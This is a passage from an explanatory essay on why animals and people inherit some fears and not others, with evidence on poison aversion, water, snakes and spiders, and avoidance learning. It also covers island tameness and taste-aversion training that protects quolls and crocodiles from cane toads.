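| Lessons stop holding soon after the animal learns them | General caution, or a fixed response if one works | Unfamiliar places that keep changing |

Poison belongs in the second row because plants and prey differ from place to place, while poison nearly always enters through the mouth.

The rule *q > p* ignores the risk that an animal will die in its first encounter, before it can learn. Suppose an inborn response protects an animal in nine encounters out of ten, whereas a learner has no protection the first time and complete protection afterwards. The rule favours learning, since 1 is greater than 0.9. But if an unprotected encounter kills 1 per cent of the time, learning is better only if the animal would meet the danger more than about ten times in its life. If it kills 90 per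 cent of the time, that threshold rises to about 25 encounters, by which point only one animal in ten of either kind would still be alive. For a danger that deadly, a mediocre inborn response is better than excellent learning unless the animal can learn from a safer source, such as a companion's fright.

Mery and Kawecki's flies seem to contradict the model, because they evolved better learning even though the same fruit was right in every generation. One way to reconcile the two is to take *p* as the reliability of the inborn preference the flies actually had. A fixed preference for the right fruit would have been perfect, but the flies started out laying only about 42 per cent of their eggs on pineapple, so learning could do better than their inborn preference.

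Models of this kind usually start with an animal that cannot learn and are used to work out when the benefits of learning would outweigh its drawbacks, such as a longer and more vulnerable youth. Hollis and Guillette question that starting point. Researchers have found associative learning in nearly half of the 30 or so insect orders, and some neuroscientists think that any nervous system will have it. Hollis and Guillette therefore suggest that models should instead describe when selection replaces learning with something more rigid. If they are right, an unlearned fear is the trait that needs a special evolutionary history, and an animal without such a fear will usually still be able to learn.

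### Infants at the water's edge

Drowning is an old danger and still a common one. *Infant Drowning Prevention* gives an estimate of about 32,000 drowning deaths in 2019 among children aged one to four. Water is easy to see, and a baby that stops at the edge is safe. One might therefore expect babies to avoid deep water without learning to.

Carolina Burnay, Rita Cordovil and colleagues tested whether babies avoid water, using a 75 cm high platform with an open drop on one side and a drop into a tub of water on the other. Of 102 babies who could crawl or walk, 30 per cent fell into the water. Those with more crawling experience were more likely to stop, but they behaved the same way on the dry side, so they were avoiding the drop rather than the water.

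The researchers then replaced the drop with a ramp that sloped down at 10 degrees into water 75 cm deep. Of 77 babies, 62 per cent went in until the water reached their chins, and experienced crawlers were no more careful than beginners. A gentle slope feels safe to crawl or walk on, and the water's surface does not seem to have made the babies wary. The two groups came from Portugal and New Zealand, so some of the gap between 30 and 62 per cent may reflect upbringing, but that cannot explain why crawling experience did not help on the ramp.

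Deep water probably fails two of the conditions, that a danger have reliable cues and that avoiding it do little harm. A shallow pool and a deep one can look alike from the bank, and most encounters with water are harmless. A child who avoided all water would be less likely to drown but would find it harder to drink and wash. Adults also carry and watch babies, which weakens selection on the babies' own behaviour. These explanations are hard to test, but they fit the babies' behaviour, which protects them where water coincides with a cue they already use.

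The table applies the conditions to this and the other dangers.

| Danger | History | Cue available without learning | Main obstacle | What people or animals seem to inherit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snakes | Millions of years | Scales and shape | Most species are harmless to large animals | Early attention and easily learned fear |
| Toxins in food | Throughout animal evolution | Taste | Poisonous foods vary by place | Neophobia and one-trial aversion |
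| Carbon dioxide | Throughout the evolution of breathing | Acidity of the blood | None | Gasping and panic |
| Carbon monoxide | Since people lit fires indoors | None until late symptoms | No usable cue | Nothing specific |
| Deep water | Throughout human evolution | The surface, but often not the depth | Most water is harmless and people need it | Caution at drops, little on slopes |
| Firearms | About 28 generations | A loud bang, after the shot | Too recent | A startle at the noise |
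| Mains electricity | Fewer than six generations | None before contact | Too recent, and invisible | Pain from the shock itself |

### Why people fear spiders

Spiders are hard to fit into this scheme. Fear of them is among the most common phobias, yet they seldom kill anyone. They are ancient, visible and easy to avoid, but they fail the remaining condition because avoiding them saves too few lives to matter. The visual-search results do not suggest a long history of danger either, since the macaques that quickly found pictures of snakes showed no such advantage with spiders.

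One proposed answer is that people are prepared to fear scorpions rather than spiders, since scorpions are deadlier and look rather similar. Nikakhtar, Prokop and Zabihzadeh (2026) tested this with an online questionnaire in which 374 people in Iran rated their fear of various chelicerates, the group that includes spiders and scorpions, and judged how alike the animals were. If fear spreads from scorpions, people should be more afraid of animals that look more like scorpions.

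Scorpions were the most feared animals in the set, and similarity to a scorpion predicted fear of the rest. People who saw the spider as relatively scorpion-like feared it more, but seeing the scorpion as spider-like did not predict fear of scorpions. This asymmetry is the most informative result, because if the two animals simply shared some frightening feature, similarity to either one should predict fear of the other. The asymmetry was not complete, though, because similarity to a spider did predict fear in some comparisons.

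Nikakhtar and colleagues conclude that spider fear is largely a by-product of scorpion fear. Their evidence that the fear spreads from scorpions is stronger than their evidence about how it began. The same people rated their fear of the animals and the similarity between them, and two animals may seem more alike to someone who fears both. Iranian adults have also had many opportunities to learn that scorpions are dangerous, and a learned fear can spread to similar animals just as an inherited one can. Children in northern Europe would be a better test, because many of them fear spiders without ever having met a scorpion. If scorpions explain their fear, the bias against scorpions must be inherited, and the children should show it when they first see a scorpion.

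It is plausible on evolutionary grounds that the fear of spiders is a by-product of a fear of scorpions. Selection acts on the response to a cue, and a cue such as a low body with many jointed legs fits both animals. Narrowing the cue would help only if running from spiders reduced people's fitness. If that reduction were too small for selection to overcome genetic drift, selection could not remove the error.

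### What genes can specify

The spider case depends on a cue that is cruder than the danger. This may reflect a general limit on what genes can specify when they build a brain. They can specify a receptor in the nose that binds a chemical in carnivores' urine, or a retinal cell that responds to dark, spreading edges. It is much harder to see how they could specify a fear of firearms or death, because people have to learn these concepts before they can fear them.

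In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that genes cannot directly make people afraid of death by wiring up a detector for thoughts about it. A person forms a concept of death from experience, and the neurons that come to represent it probably differ from one brain to the next. The genome is fixed before any of this happens, so to connect the concept directly to fear, it would need to contain instructions for finding those neurons in a brain that has not yet learned anything. Turner compares this to the difficulty researchers have in locating a concept such as "tree" inside a trained neural network, even when they can inspect the whole network.

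A gene cannot point to something that has no predictable location, and more storage would not change that. Hledík and colleagues estimate that selection can write a great deal of information into a genome.

Some learned concepts do have fairly predictable locations in the brain, however. Areas that respond to faces are in much the same part of the cortex in most people, so genes might be able to connect that whole region to something else. But these areas seem to depend on experience. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual face areas. A connection to a region a centimetre across would also be too coarse to target the particular cells that distinguish a loaded gun from a toy.

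Turner's argument also allows for complex inborn abilities. The newly hatched chicks that searched behind a wide enough screen had some grasp of hidden objects without practice. If a brain can develop a capacity without learning it, genes can presumably connect that capacity to behaviour. The limit applies to what an animal must learn first, and a chick and a child will differ in how much they must learn.

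People do become afraid of death and guns, so something must connect learned concepts to fear. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on brain theory and AI safety, proposes an explanation in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He divides the brain into two parts. One learns from scratch and includes the cortex and much of the amygdala. The other, the "steering" part, is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and natural selection has largely built it in advance. The steering part has its own crude senses, which might react, for example, to something small and dark that scuttles.

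When the crude detector responds, it sets off a bodily alarm, and the learning part is trained to predict that alarm from whatever is active in it at that moment. This training can follow the rule that Stussi fitted to people's expectations of a shock, with the inborn alarm in place of the shock. At a learning rate of 0.3, the alarm predicted by a child's concept of a spider would rise from 0 to about 0.76 out of 1 after four frights. The prediction from the concept of a kitchen, where the frights happened, would rise too, but it would fall again over the many quiet hours the child spends there. Eventually the word "spider" or a web in the corner can make the child uneasy, although neither would trigger the original detector. The child can learn this without being bitten, and the genome does not have to encode the concept of a spider.

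Babies' wariness of heights may develop in a similar way, trained by unsteadiness at the edge. The looming response shows that a mouse's midbrain contains a simple detector connected to defensive behaviour. Infant capuchins with a damaged superior colliculus kept reaching past the model snake, which is consistent with primates having a similar detector. Nobody has yet found a spider or snake detector in the human midbrain, or observed one training a later fear. Byrnes's account predicts that a fear can start out broader than the danger, since the detector that trains it does not distinguish a scorpion from a house spider.

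### Dangers that leave no survivors

Natural selection produces inherited caution when cautious individuals survive a danger more often than bold ones and so leave more young. A danger that kills every member of a species cannot have this effect, because neither the cautious nor the bold leave any young. The replicator equation divides each variant's fitness by the average fitness, and here both are zero, so the result is undefined.

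Every living species therefore descends from ancestors that never met such a danger or met it only in a form that some of them survived. A lineage's history is a biased sample, like the lucky rat's experience. Suppose 1,000 isolated populations each have a 1-in-1,000 chance per generation of meeting something that wipes them out. After 1,000 generations, about 368 would remain. Their members would have inherited nothing from the other 632, so a biologist who studied their fears would find no trace of what wiped those populations out.

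Narrowly surviving a catastrophe does little to help a lineage evolve a fear of it. Some animals survived the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, and small bodies and flexible diets may have helped them. But mammals did not evolve a fear of asteroids, because an impact on that scale happened only once, with no cue that animals could have used and little they could have done in response.

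Selection between populations could in principle favour a protective trait that selection within them cannot. Suppose half of the 1,000 populations have a trait that halves their risk of being wiped out. After 1,000 generations, about 303 of those 500 would survive, compared with 184 of the others, so the trait's share would rise from 50 to 62 per cent. This requires hundreds of separate populations and assumes that in each one either all the animals have the trait or none do. If the two types live together and the trait lowers its carriers' fitness by 0.5 per cent, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers halves about every 138 generations and falls about 150-fold over 1,000 generations. In most populations, the trait would have become rare long before the danger arrived.

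## Why inherited caution gives many false alarms and is hard to correct

Natural selection can favour a defence that is usually unnecessary. A mouse that runs from every dark shape overhead will run from many harmless birds. How readily it should run depends on how much it loses by running and how much harm a hawk would do.

### When fleeing pays

Suppose that fleeing costs an animal *C*, in energy or lost food, whether or not there is any danger, and that it completely prevents a harm *H*. If the probability of danger is *p*, staying costs *pH* on average. The animal should flee when *pH* is greater than *C*, or

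*p > C / H*

In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) gives the example of a noise that might have come from a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 per cent. At exactly 1 per cent, an animal that fled from 100 such noises would use 10,000 calories to avoid one equally harmful attack, and the other 99 alarms would be false.

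Nesse named the principle after smoke detectors, whose occasional false alarms people tolerate because a missed fire would be much worse. He applies it to panic, coughing, vomiting and other defences that do little harm compared with the harm they can prevent. The principle helps explain why doctors can often suppress these responses safely, and why doing so is occasionally harmful, as when a patient whose cough was suppressed after surgery develops pneumonia.

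Nesse's figure of 99 per cent false alarms in the lion example applies only to noises at the threshold for fleeing. If an animal flees from 100 noises that each have a 2 per cent chance of coming from a lion and from 10 that each have a 50 per cent chance, it will escape about seven lions, and about 94 per cent of its alarms will be false. The rule also assumes that fleeing always works. If it works only half the time, the threshold doubles from 1 to 2 per cent.

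Better information reduces false alarms without adding risk. Suppose lions make 20 of every 1,000 noises an animal hears. If the animal cannot tell the noises apart, it should flee from all of them, and 980 of those flights will be false alarms. If it could recognise 900 of the harmless noises, it would have 80 false alarms and still escape every lion.

The smoke detector principle explains why a healthy animal has frequent false alarms. Meacham and Bergstrom (2016) argue in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* that it doesn't explain why a minority of people have far more anxiety than the rest, or why they keep avoiding things that are harmless or even good for them.

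### Expecting danger or weighing it heavily

Haselton and Nettle (2006) apply similar reasoning to beliefs in *The Paranoid Optimist*, which sets out *error management theory*. The theory holds that if one kind of mistake consistently reduced fitness more than another during evolution, selection should have favoured a bias towards the less harmful mistake. Johnson and colleagues (2013) give the example that people sometimes mistake sticks for snakes, which is harmless, but rarely mistake snakes for sticks.

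McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, object that when one error is more harmful than another, this justifies biased behaviour but not biased beliefs. A walker can be 95 per cent sure that a dark shape on the path is a stick and still step around it. Similarly, frequent coughing may reflect how much more harmful disease is than a cough, rather than an overestimate of how likely disease is. On this reading, error management theory adds little to ordinary decision theory.

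McKay and Efferson allow one exception, which is judging when an approaching object will arrive. Here people do better to err on the early side. It would be best to judge the time accurately and get ready early, but if accurate judgement demands too much of the brain, a belief that errs on the safe side may be the best selection can achieve.

Under the avoidance rule, an animal's behaviour does not show how likely it thinks harm is. One rat might give a cue a 50 per cent chance of bringing a harm worth 10 units of food, while another gives it a 5 per cent chance of bringing a harm worth 100. For both rats *pH* is 5, so each will give up at most 5 units of food to avoid the cue. Both have a danger prior, but only the first expects danger to be likely. McKay and Efferson add that animals may also differ in whether they think the two mistakes have unequal costs at all, and conclude that behaviour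 leaves claims about cognition "radically underdetermined".

The same difficulty arises with real species. Oldfield mice need a darker looming disc than deer mice do before they run. They might think an attack is less likely, or they might see greater drawbacks in running across an open field.

### Experiments that could separate the two

An experimenter could tell the two rats apart by making the harm certain and measuring how much food each gives up to avoid it. The first would give up 10 units and the second 100. If each rat weighs harms in proportion to their likelihood, its estimate of the harm's probability is the amount it gives up when the harm is uncertain divided by the amount it gives up when the harm is certain.

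Another way would be to give both rats the same long experience of the cue. Both should come to expect the true risk, though they may still value the harm differently. If the true risk is 2 per cent and a rat loses 1 unit by avoiding the cue, the first rat should eventually stop avoiding it, because *pH* falls to 0.2, while the second should continue, because *pH* is still 2. The experimenter would have to make sure both rats kept meeting the cue.

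In experiments with people, researchers can state the probabilities and vary the costs. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, asked volunteers to guess whether a hidden state was red or blue. Red had a one-in-three chance, and each person received a hint that was right 60 per cent of the time. After a red hint, the chance of red is about 43 per cent by Bayes' rule, so blue is still the better guess if both mistakes cost 6 Swiss francs. If the cost of wrongly guessing blue rises to 12 francs, red becomes the better guess, although the probability has not changed.

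Unequal costs shifted people's guesses. The researchers also described the payoffs in the red state as rewards and punishments, hoping to bias beliefs by suggesting a hidden agent, but this had no detectable effect. The wording may have been too weak to trigger any bias people have.

Brain activity could provide separate evidence. *Distinct Neural Correlates of Expected Value and Bayesian Posterior Estimates* (2026) reports that during an avoidance task, one signal in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, tracked the probability of an outcome and another tracked its expected value. The two signals were independent and came from different parts of that area.

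### How avoidance prevents its own correction

Suppose a feeding patch harms an animal on 10 per cent of visits, and the animal leaves for good the first time it is harmed. The chance of making ten visits unharmed is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so about 65 per cent of animals will have left by then. They will leave even if the food makes the patch excellent on balance. An animal that has left learns nothing more about the patch, but one that wrongly trusts a bad patch keeps returning and, if it survives, soon discovers its mistake.

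Leaving for good after one harm is a crude rule, but Meacham and Bergstrom found the same imbalance in a model of animals that learn as well as possible. In it, a fox can dig up burrows, gaining 1 unit if it finds a rabbit and losing 1 if it finds a badger. Badgers occupy a quarter of the burrows in a good area and three-quarters in a bad one. The fox initially treats the two kinds of area as equally likely.

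Each badger triples the odds that the area is bad, and each rabbit divides them by three. The best strategy is to stop digging once the fox has found two more badgers than rabbits, when the chance that the area is bad reaches 90 per cent. In a good area, one fox in nine will eventually reach that point by bad luck. After 20 burrows, 11.1 per cent of foxes in good areas wrongly believed that the area was probably bad, but only 0.2 per cent of those in bad areas made the opposite mistake. If foxes kept digging for longer, some of the unlucky ones would learn that their area was good, but the average payoff would fall, so selection would not favour this strategy.

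An inherited expectation of danger can make the problem worse. By the same arithmetic, a fox born 75 per cent sure that its area is bad would stop digging as soon as it had found one more badger than rabbits. This would happen to a third of such foxes in a good area. A fox born 90 per cent sure would never dig at all, so it would never find the evidence to correct its belief.

In a second version of the model, the fox can listen at each burrow, so it learns a little even when it does not dig. The imbalance is smaller but remains, with 8.8 per cent of foxes in good areas becoming too wary and 4.5 per cent in bad areas becoming too trusting. Bad luck can therefore explain why only a minority become overcautious. However, the model's badgers injure foxes but never kill them. If they could kill, an overly bold fox might not live to correct its mistake either.

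### Bold and timid mice

Mice differ in this way even when nothing harms them. In 2022 Akiti and colleagues put an unfamiliar object in an arena that 26 mice already knew. Every mouse at first approached cautiously, keeping its tail behind it. Twelve later came close with their tails exposed, then gradually lost interest. Five others also began exposing their tails but kept visiting about as much as before. The remaining nine stayed cautious.

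A later Bayesian model explains these differences by giving each mouse its own expectation of danger. The mouse expects the risk of detection by a predator to rise with time spent at the object, and each safe visit lowers that expectation. Its curiosity runs down at the object and refills at the nest. In the model, bold mice start with flexible expectations and think long visits are fairly safe, whereas timid mice start with high, rigid expectations of danger.

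Suppose two mice both expect a predator on 20 per cent of visits. The flexible mouse is only as sure of this as if it had made one earlier visit, while the rigid mouse is as sure as if it had made 100. After ten safe visits, the flexible mouse expects a predator on about 2 per cent of visits, but the rigid one still expects one on about 18 per cent. Timid mice in the model also make only short visits, which reveal little about whether long ones are safe, and their curiosity runs out before their expectations change much.

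In the model, a mouse can also give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and the data were not enough to separate this from a high expectation of danger. Differences in expectation alone reproduced the full range of behaviour, but differences in weighting alone could not explain why some mice treated short visits as safe and long ones as dangerous. This favours differences in expectation, but only if the model describes the mice correctly. Akiti and colleagues instead proposed that mice learn how threatening the object is without planning ahead.

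If the model is right, forcing timid mice to stay near the object should make them bolder sooner. Mice that aren't forced should also become confident eventually, because nothing bad ever happens, but the experiment ended too early to test this.

### Avoidance that outlasts fear

People can keep avoiding something even after most of their fear has gone. Vervliet and Indekeu (2015), in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, showed volunteers pictures of a room in which a lamp turned blue before a shock. The volunteers then learned to cancel the shock by clicking a red button, and their fear declined. When the researchers removed the button, fear returned sharply, then faded as the blue lamp appeared 8 or 12 times without a shock. When the button came back, people clicked it again, although less often than before.

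In a second experiment, the button stayed on the screen and the researchers told people not to click it. People again resumed clicking once the researchers allowed it, but this method reduced clicking more than removing the button had. Each experiment had only 20 participants. Extinction was also incomplete in both, so people still thought the blue lamp was somewhat more dangerous than a yellow one that had never come with a shock.

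The avoidance rule suggests why a little remaining fear might be enough to keep people clicking. Clicking took almost no effort, so it was worth doing even if the chance of a shock was tiny. Clicking also made it harder to learn that the lamp was safe, because a person who clicked and received no shock could credit the button.

Avoidance can also persist when it means giving something up. In an experiment by Bravo-Rivera and colleagues, hungry rats could press a lever for food and risk a shock, or stand on a safe platform without food. The researchers then removed the platform and stopped the shocks. Once the rats no longer froze, the researchers put the platform back, and the rats returned to it. *Costly pain avoidance and its impact on the modulation and extinction* reports that healthy people also kept avoiding pain when their choice made the pain less predictable. *The CogLearn Toolkit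 for Unity* found that people moving freely in virtual reality still showed some avoidance during extinction, even though the researchers had asked them to approach the cue.

*A systematic review of human avoidance learning* (Mancinelli and Bach, 2026) compared theories of avoidance against 116 studies. The evidence favoured accounts in which people work out what their actions are likely to achieve, and counted against theories based on simple associations. According to the University of Bonn's announcement of the review, the effort or loss involved in avoiding a threat and how well avoidance works also seem to matter, as the avoidance rule would predict. But no theory explained all the findings. Most experiments also gave people much simpler choices than everyday life does, so careful inference may be harder than the results suggest.

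### Harmless experience before a fright

An animal that avoids a cue cannot easily learn that the cue is safe, but harmless experience before the first fright can stop the fear from forming. Suppose a person expects one snake encounter in five to end badly, and is as sure of this as if they had already had five encounters and one had gone badly. A bite at the first real encounter would raise the expected risk to about 33 per cent. If 100 harmless encounters came first, the same bite would leave the expected risk at about 2 per cent.

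The best evidence comes from a 1986 experiment by Mineka and Cook. Monkeys that had first watched other monkeys behave calmly around snakes did not become afraid when they later watched monkeys that feared snakes. Monkeys that had only been near snakes themselves did become afraid. Harmless encounters with snakes were therefore not enough to prevent the fear, perhaps because a calm companion is stronger evidence of safety than a snake that does nothing.

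Coelho, Polák and colleagues (2021), in *Fear inoculation among snake experts*, looked for similar protection in people in Thailand. They gave a 12-point questionnaire on fear of snakes to 14 experts who handled venomous snakes daily, 28 firemen who removed snakes from houses, and 71 students who had never handled snakes. The experts scored 0.4 on average, the firemen 3.2 and the students 4.4. The 19 people who had been bitten by a snake averaged 0.6, compared with 4.2 for everyone else.

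People who are afraid of snakes are unlikely to choose to work with them, so these figures do not show that experience reduced the fear. People who had been bitten also had much more experience of snakes, so the figures do not show that bites are reassuring either. The groups also differed by sex. All the firemen and 13 of the 14 experts were men, while most of the students were women. Students with at least some experience of snakes scored lower than the other students, but the difference was not statistically significant.

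In a survey of Igbo people in Nigeria, those who met snakes more often feared them less, but those with a history of snakebite were more likely to kill them. Coelho and colleagues suggest that the danger from local snakes may explain this, since about 12 per cent of the people surveyed knew someone in their community who had died of a bite. To test whether early experience is protective, researchers would need to measure people's fear before they start working with snakes, then follow them through their first bites.

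Losing the fear can be dangerous too. Coelho and colleagues note that people who live close to snakes suffer more bites, which they attribute to both more frequent contact and a lack of fear.

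## New dangers and outdated fears

A danger prior suits the conditions in which earlier generations lived. When those conditions change, an animal may lack a fear it now needs. For example, a lizard on a remote island may let a newly arrived cat walk up to it. An animal may also keep its fear of a snake that no longer lives in the area. Or an old defence may become harmful, as when a hedgehog rolls into a ball in front of a car.

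### Lizards and quolls on islands

Charles Darwin noticed that animals on remote islands often let people come very close. He thought they had lost their escape behaviour because predators were rare there and fleeing takes time and energy. Cooper, Pyron and Garland (2014), in *Island tameness*, tested this with published data on 66 lizard species from five continents and many islands. Researchers had walked steadily towards each lizard and recorded how far away it was when it fled. Island species let people come closer than mainland species did, and the effect was stronger on islands farther from the mainland. Among island species, distance from the mainland, body size and the researcher's walking speed together explained about 65 per cent of the variation in how close people could get.

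Models that ignored the lizards' family tree fitted the data better than models that included it, which suggests that local conditions matter more than ancestry. This counts against the explanation that naturally tame lizards are better at settling on islands. The data do not show how much of the tameness is inherited, because a wild lizard may be tame only because nothing has ever chased it.

Northern quolls, cat-sized marsupial hunters from northern Australia, provide better evidence of inheritance. In 2003 conservationists moved some to islands to protect them from invasive, poisonous cane toads. In *The perils of paradise*, Jolly, Webb and Phillips (2018) compared quolls from one predator-free island with mainland quolls. Mainland quolls avoided the smell of feral cats and dingoes, and so did their captive-born young. The island quolls showed no aversion after only 13 generations without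 these predators. When conservationists returned some island quolls to the mainland in 2016, cats and dingoes killed many of them, and the team soon stopped the releases, according to Science News Explores' *Uh oh! New approach to saving this species imperiled it*.

Suppose that the share of island quolls that avoided the smells fell from 90 per cent to 10 per cent in only thirteen generations. By the same arithmetic as for the avoiding variant, wary quolls would have left about 29 per cent fewer young than bold ones in every generation. The island population outgrew its food supply within four years, so bold quolls may have had a large advantage in the competition for food. Chance could also have contributed, since the population began with a small group.

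### Moose that had lived without wolves

People exterminated wolves and bears in parts of North America and Scandinavia, but the predators have begun to return. In *Recolonizing carnivores and naive prey*, Berger, Swenson and Persson (2001) studied moose whose ancestors had lived without dangerous predators for 50 to 130 years. The researchers played recordings of wolf howls and coyote calls and presented the scents of wolves and grizzly bears, with human urine as a control. They sometimes wore a moose costume to get close enough to the animals.

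*Yellowstone Moose Have Lost Some Spring in Their Step* (Wildlife Conservation Society, 2001) reports that moose in predator-free areas were six times less likely to recognise predator cues than moose in Alaska, where the predators had never left. Alaskan moose often stopped feeding or took a defensive posture. In Scandinavia, returning brown bears killed unusually large numbers of adult moose.

Moose mothers near Yellowstone that lost calves to wolves became five times more sensitive to wolf calls. Berger thought losing one calf might be enough to make a mother as wary as an Alaskan moose. The mother can learn from the attack because the wolves kill her calf and leave her alive.

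Berger's later work on other species makes it less likely that a bereaved mother is simply more nervous about every sound. He played elk and bison the calls of howler monkeys, which resemble wolf howls, and Live Science reports that the animals largely ignored these calls. They therefore seemed to recognise the predators' calls in particular.

Greater wariness does not always make prey harder to catch, and some moose may not become warier at all. In *Cross-continental differences in patterns of predation*, Sand, Wikenros and colleagues (2006) found no sign that Scandinavian moose had changed their behaviour in ways that reduced wolves' success, even in territories wolves had occupied for up to 21 years. *Wolf predation on moose and roe deer* reports that Scandinavian wolves succeeded in 43 per cent of their moose hunts, a higher rate than in most North American studies.

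Hunting by people may explain the difference. Moose that stand their ground have a good chance against wolves, but they are easy targets for a hunter with a rifle. People became the main killers of Scandinavian moose while wolves were absent, and *Mobility of moose* suggests that this prevented the moose from adapting to wolves again. Sand and colleagues also attribute the contrast partly to the methods and intensity of hunting during the twentieth century. If so, hunters may have left fewer moose that stood their ground by the time the wolves came back. But nobody has shown that the difference between the two continents is inherited.

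### Ground squirrels that still recognise snakes

Some fears last long after the danger has gone. The psychologist Richard Coss and his colleagues studied California ground squirrels, which wave their tails and kick sand at rattlesnakes. Some populations have lived without snakes for an estimated 70,000 to 300,000 years but still recognise them. Some squirrels also have blood that resists rattlesnake venom, but this resistance seems to decline much sooner. Arctic ground squirrels, whose ancestors may have lived without snakes for about three million years, no longer defend themselves effectively against them.

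A response can last this long only if it has almost no drawbacks or is useful in some other way. If a squirrel generation lasts two years, 300,000 years is 150,000 generations. A fitness loss of 1 in 16,000 per generation would reduce a response from 99 per cent of a large population to 1 per cent in that time. But a squirrel that never meets a snake loses no feeding time to kicking sand at snakes, so the response may do it no harm. A lizard that keeps running from harmless animals loses time and food every day, which may be why general wariness disappears faster.

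The island quolls do not fit this explanation, because they had no cats or dingoes to smell and still lost their aversion quickly. Perhaps their aversion to the smells was part of a more general fearfulness. In farm animals, fearfulness is genetically linked to lower fertility, so selection for faster breeding could have removed the quolls' fearfulness and the aversion with it.

### The multipredator hypothesis

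In 2006 the biologist Daniel Blumstein proposed that an animal's defences against different predators evolve together. According to his *multipredator hypothesis*, the presence of any predator may be enough to preserve defences against others that have disappeared. For example, selection by hawks could maintain a squirrel's response to snakes if the same genes affect its responses to both predators. If every predator disappears, all the defences should decline quickly.

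Tammar wallabies, small relatives of kangaroos, provide some of the best evidence for the hypothesis. Those on Australia's Kangaroo Island had been cut off from most mammalian predators for about 9,500 years but still lived with eagles. They became more watchful when Blumstein and his colleagues showed them a model fox or cat. Wallabies in New Zealand had lived without any predators for only about 130 years, yet they no longer responded to the models. The quolls on the predator-free island also fit the hypothesis.

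Other cases count against the hypothesis that the remaining predators preserve defences against those that are gone. Some island lizards, kangaroos and wallabies are less cautious than their mainland relatives even though a few predators remain. Foxes, bears and eagles hunt Arctic ground squirrels, but the squirrels have not kept an effective defence against snakes. Human hunting did not preserve the Scandinavian moose's defences against wolves either. The hypothesis is most plausible when one defence works against several predators. Watching for movement helps against both foxes and eagles, but standing firm helps against wolves and not against guns.

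### The first cane toad

People brought cane toads to Queensland in 1935 to control beetles in sugar cane. The toads didn't control the beetles, but they spread across northern Australia. Their toxins are very different from those of native frogs, and most large predators that try to eat an adult toad die within minutes. Populations of yellow-spotted monitors, which are large lizards, have fallen by more than 90 per cent in many places, and some freshwater crocodile populations have fallen by about 70 per cent. Many quoll populations have died out.

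A one-trial aversion could protect these predators, but the first adult toad usually kills them before they can learn. A quoll can die without swallowing the toad, because the toxin enters its blood through the lining of its mouth.

Ward-Fear et al. (2016) explain that small predators suffer much less than large ones because they attack small toads, which contain too little toxin to kill them. Large predators attack large toads, and very large toads dominate the front of the invasion. Suppose that a monitor attacks the first toad it meets and survives to learn from it only if the toad is small. If one in ten of the first toads is small, a tenth of the monitors survive. If conservationists release enough young toads beforehand to raise that share to nine in ten, nine-tenths of the monitors survive, even though just as many large toads arrive afterwards.

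### Training quolls

In *Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator*, O'Donnell, Webb and Shine (2010) trained 31 young captive quolls and left another 31 untrained. They gave each trained quoll a dead toad weighing less than 2 grams, laced with a drug that causes nausea. They then fitted all the quolls with radio collars and released them where toads were common.

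| Group | Confirmed deaths from toads | Estimated daily survival |
|---|---|---|
| Trained females | 0 of 16 | 94% |
| Trained males | 2 of 14 | 88% |
| Untrained females | 0 of 15 | 84% |
| Untrained males | 5 of 17 | 58% |

The survival estimates are too low because some quolls counted as dead had only left the area. At a daily survival rate of 58 per cent, fewer than one untrained male in 200 would last ten days. The comparison between groups is more informative, and training helped both sexes. Females probably did better because they are more cautious with large, unfamiliar prey. Males often attack without sniffing first and are more likely to bite the toad's poison glands.

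The drug used in training also kills parasitic worms, so it may have improved the quolls' health as well as teaching them to avoid toads. Two trained males still attacked large toads, perhaps because they had learned only about small ones.

Even a rare lapse matters when toads are common. O'Donnell and colleagues counted an average of 3.5 adult toads along the routes of untrained quolls and 5.3 along those of trained ones. A quoll that met just one toad a night, refused 99 out of 100 and died the first time it attacked would have less than a 3 per cent chance of surviving a year. Still, some trained quolls were known to be alive among toads four months after release. In later work in Kakadu National Park, some trained quolls had young, and two of those young also bred, according to NESP Landscapes' *Teaching quolls not to eat cane toads*.

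### Baits for crocodiles and young toads for monitors

Conservationists cannot catch and train every wild predator, so they have tried training animals where they live. For *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders* (2024), Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues hung 2,395 toad carcasses above the water in four gorge systems in north-western Australia. They had removed the poisonous parts and injected the meat with lithium chloride, the substance that made Garcia's rats ill.

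Crocodiles took 92 per cent of the baits on the first day and 51 per cent on the fifth. At one site, the researchers also offered chicken, and crocodiles took almost all of both foods on the first day. On the fifth day they took 76 per cent of the chicken but only 26 per cent of the toads, so loss of appetite cannot explain the whole change.

The best records of deaths come from Danggu Geikie Gorge, where toads arrived in 2019. The researchers put out baits there in September and October 2021, but put none at Roundwater, a nearby group of pools. Percentages are shares of the estimated local population.

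| Year | Crocodiles found dead at Danggu | Crocodiles found dead at Roundwater |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 (0.5%) | No figure |
| 2019 | 60 (33%) | No figure |
| 2020 | 63 (30%) | 6 (20%) |
| 2021 | 12, including 3 after baiting (1.5%) | 8 (40%) |
| 2022 | 21 (11%) | 8 (36%) |

Ward-Fear and colleagues report that deaths fell by 95 per cent immediately after baiting, but this figure compares the last weeks of one season with whole earlier seasons. Only nine crocodiles had died at Danggu by the end of the baiting in 2021, so deaths had probably begun to fall already, perhaps because toads had killed many of the crocodiles most likely to eat them. The 2022 figures are a fairer test. Deaths at Danggu were a third of the 2020 number, while the death rate at Roundwater remained high. This still supports baiting, though there was only one small comparison site.

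The aversion may not last a full year in every crocodile. When the researchers returned to another gorge in 2022, crocodiles again took many baits at first, then stopped sooner than they had in 2021. Some had probably lost their aversion and relearned it quickly. Others may have been newcomers, but the researchers could not tell because they could not identify individuals. Nobody found another dead crocodile in that gorge after the first baiting, but Ward-Fear and colleagues recommend repeating the treatment for several years.

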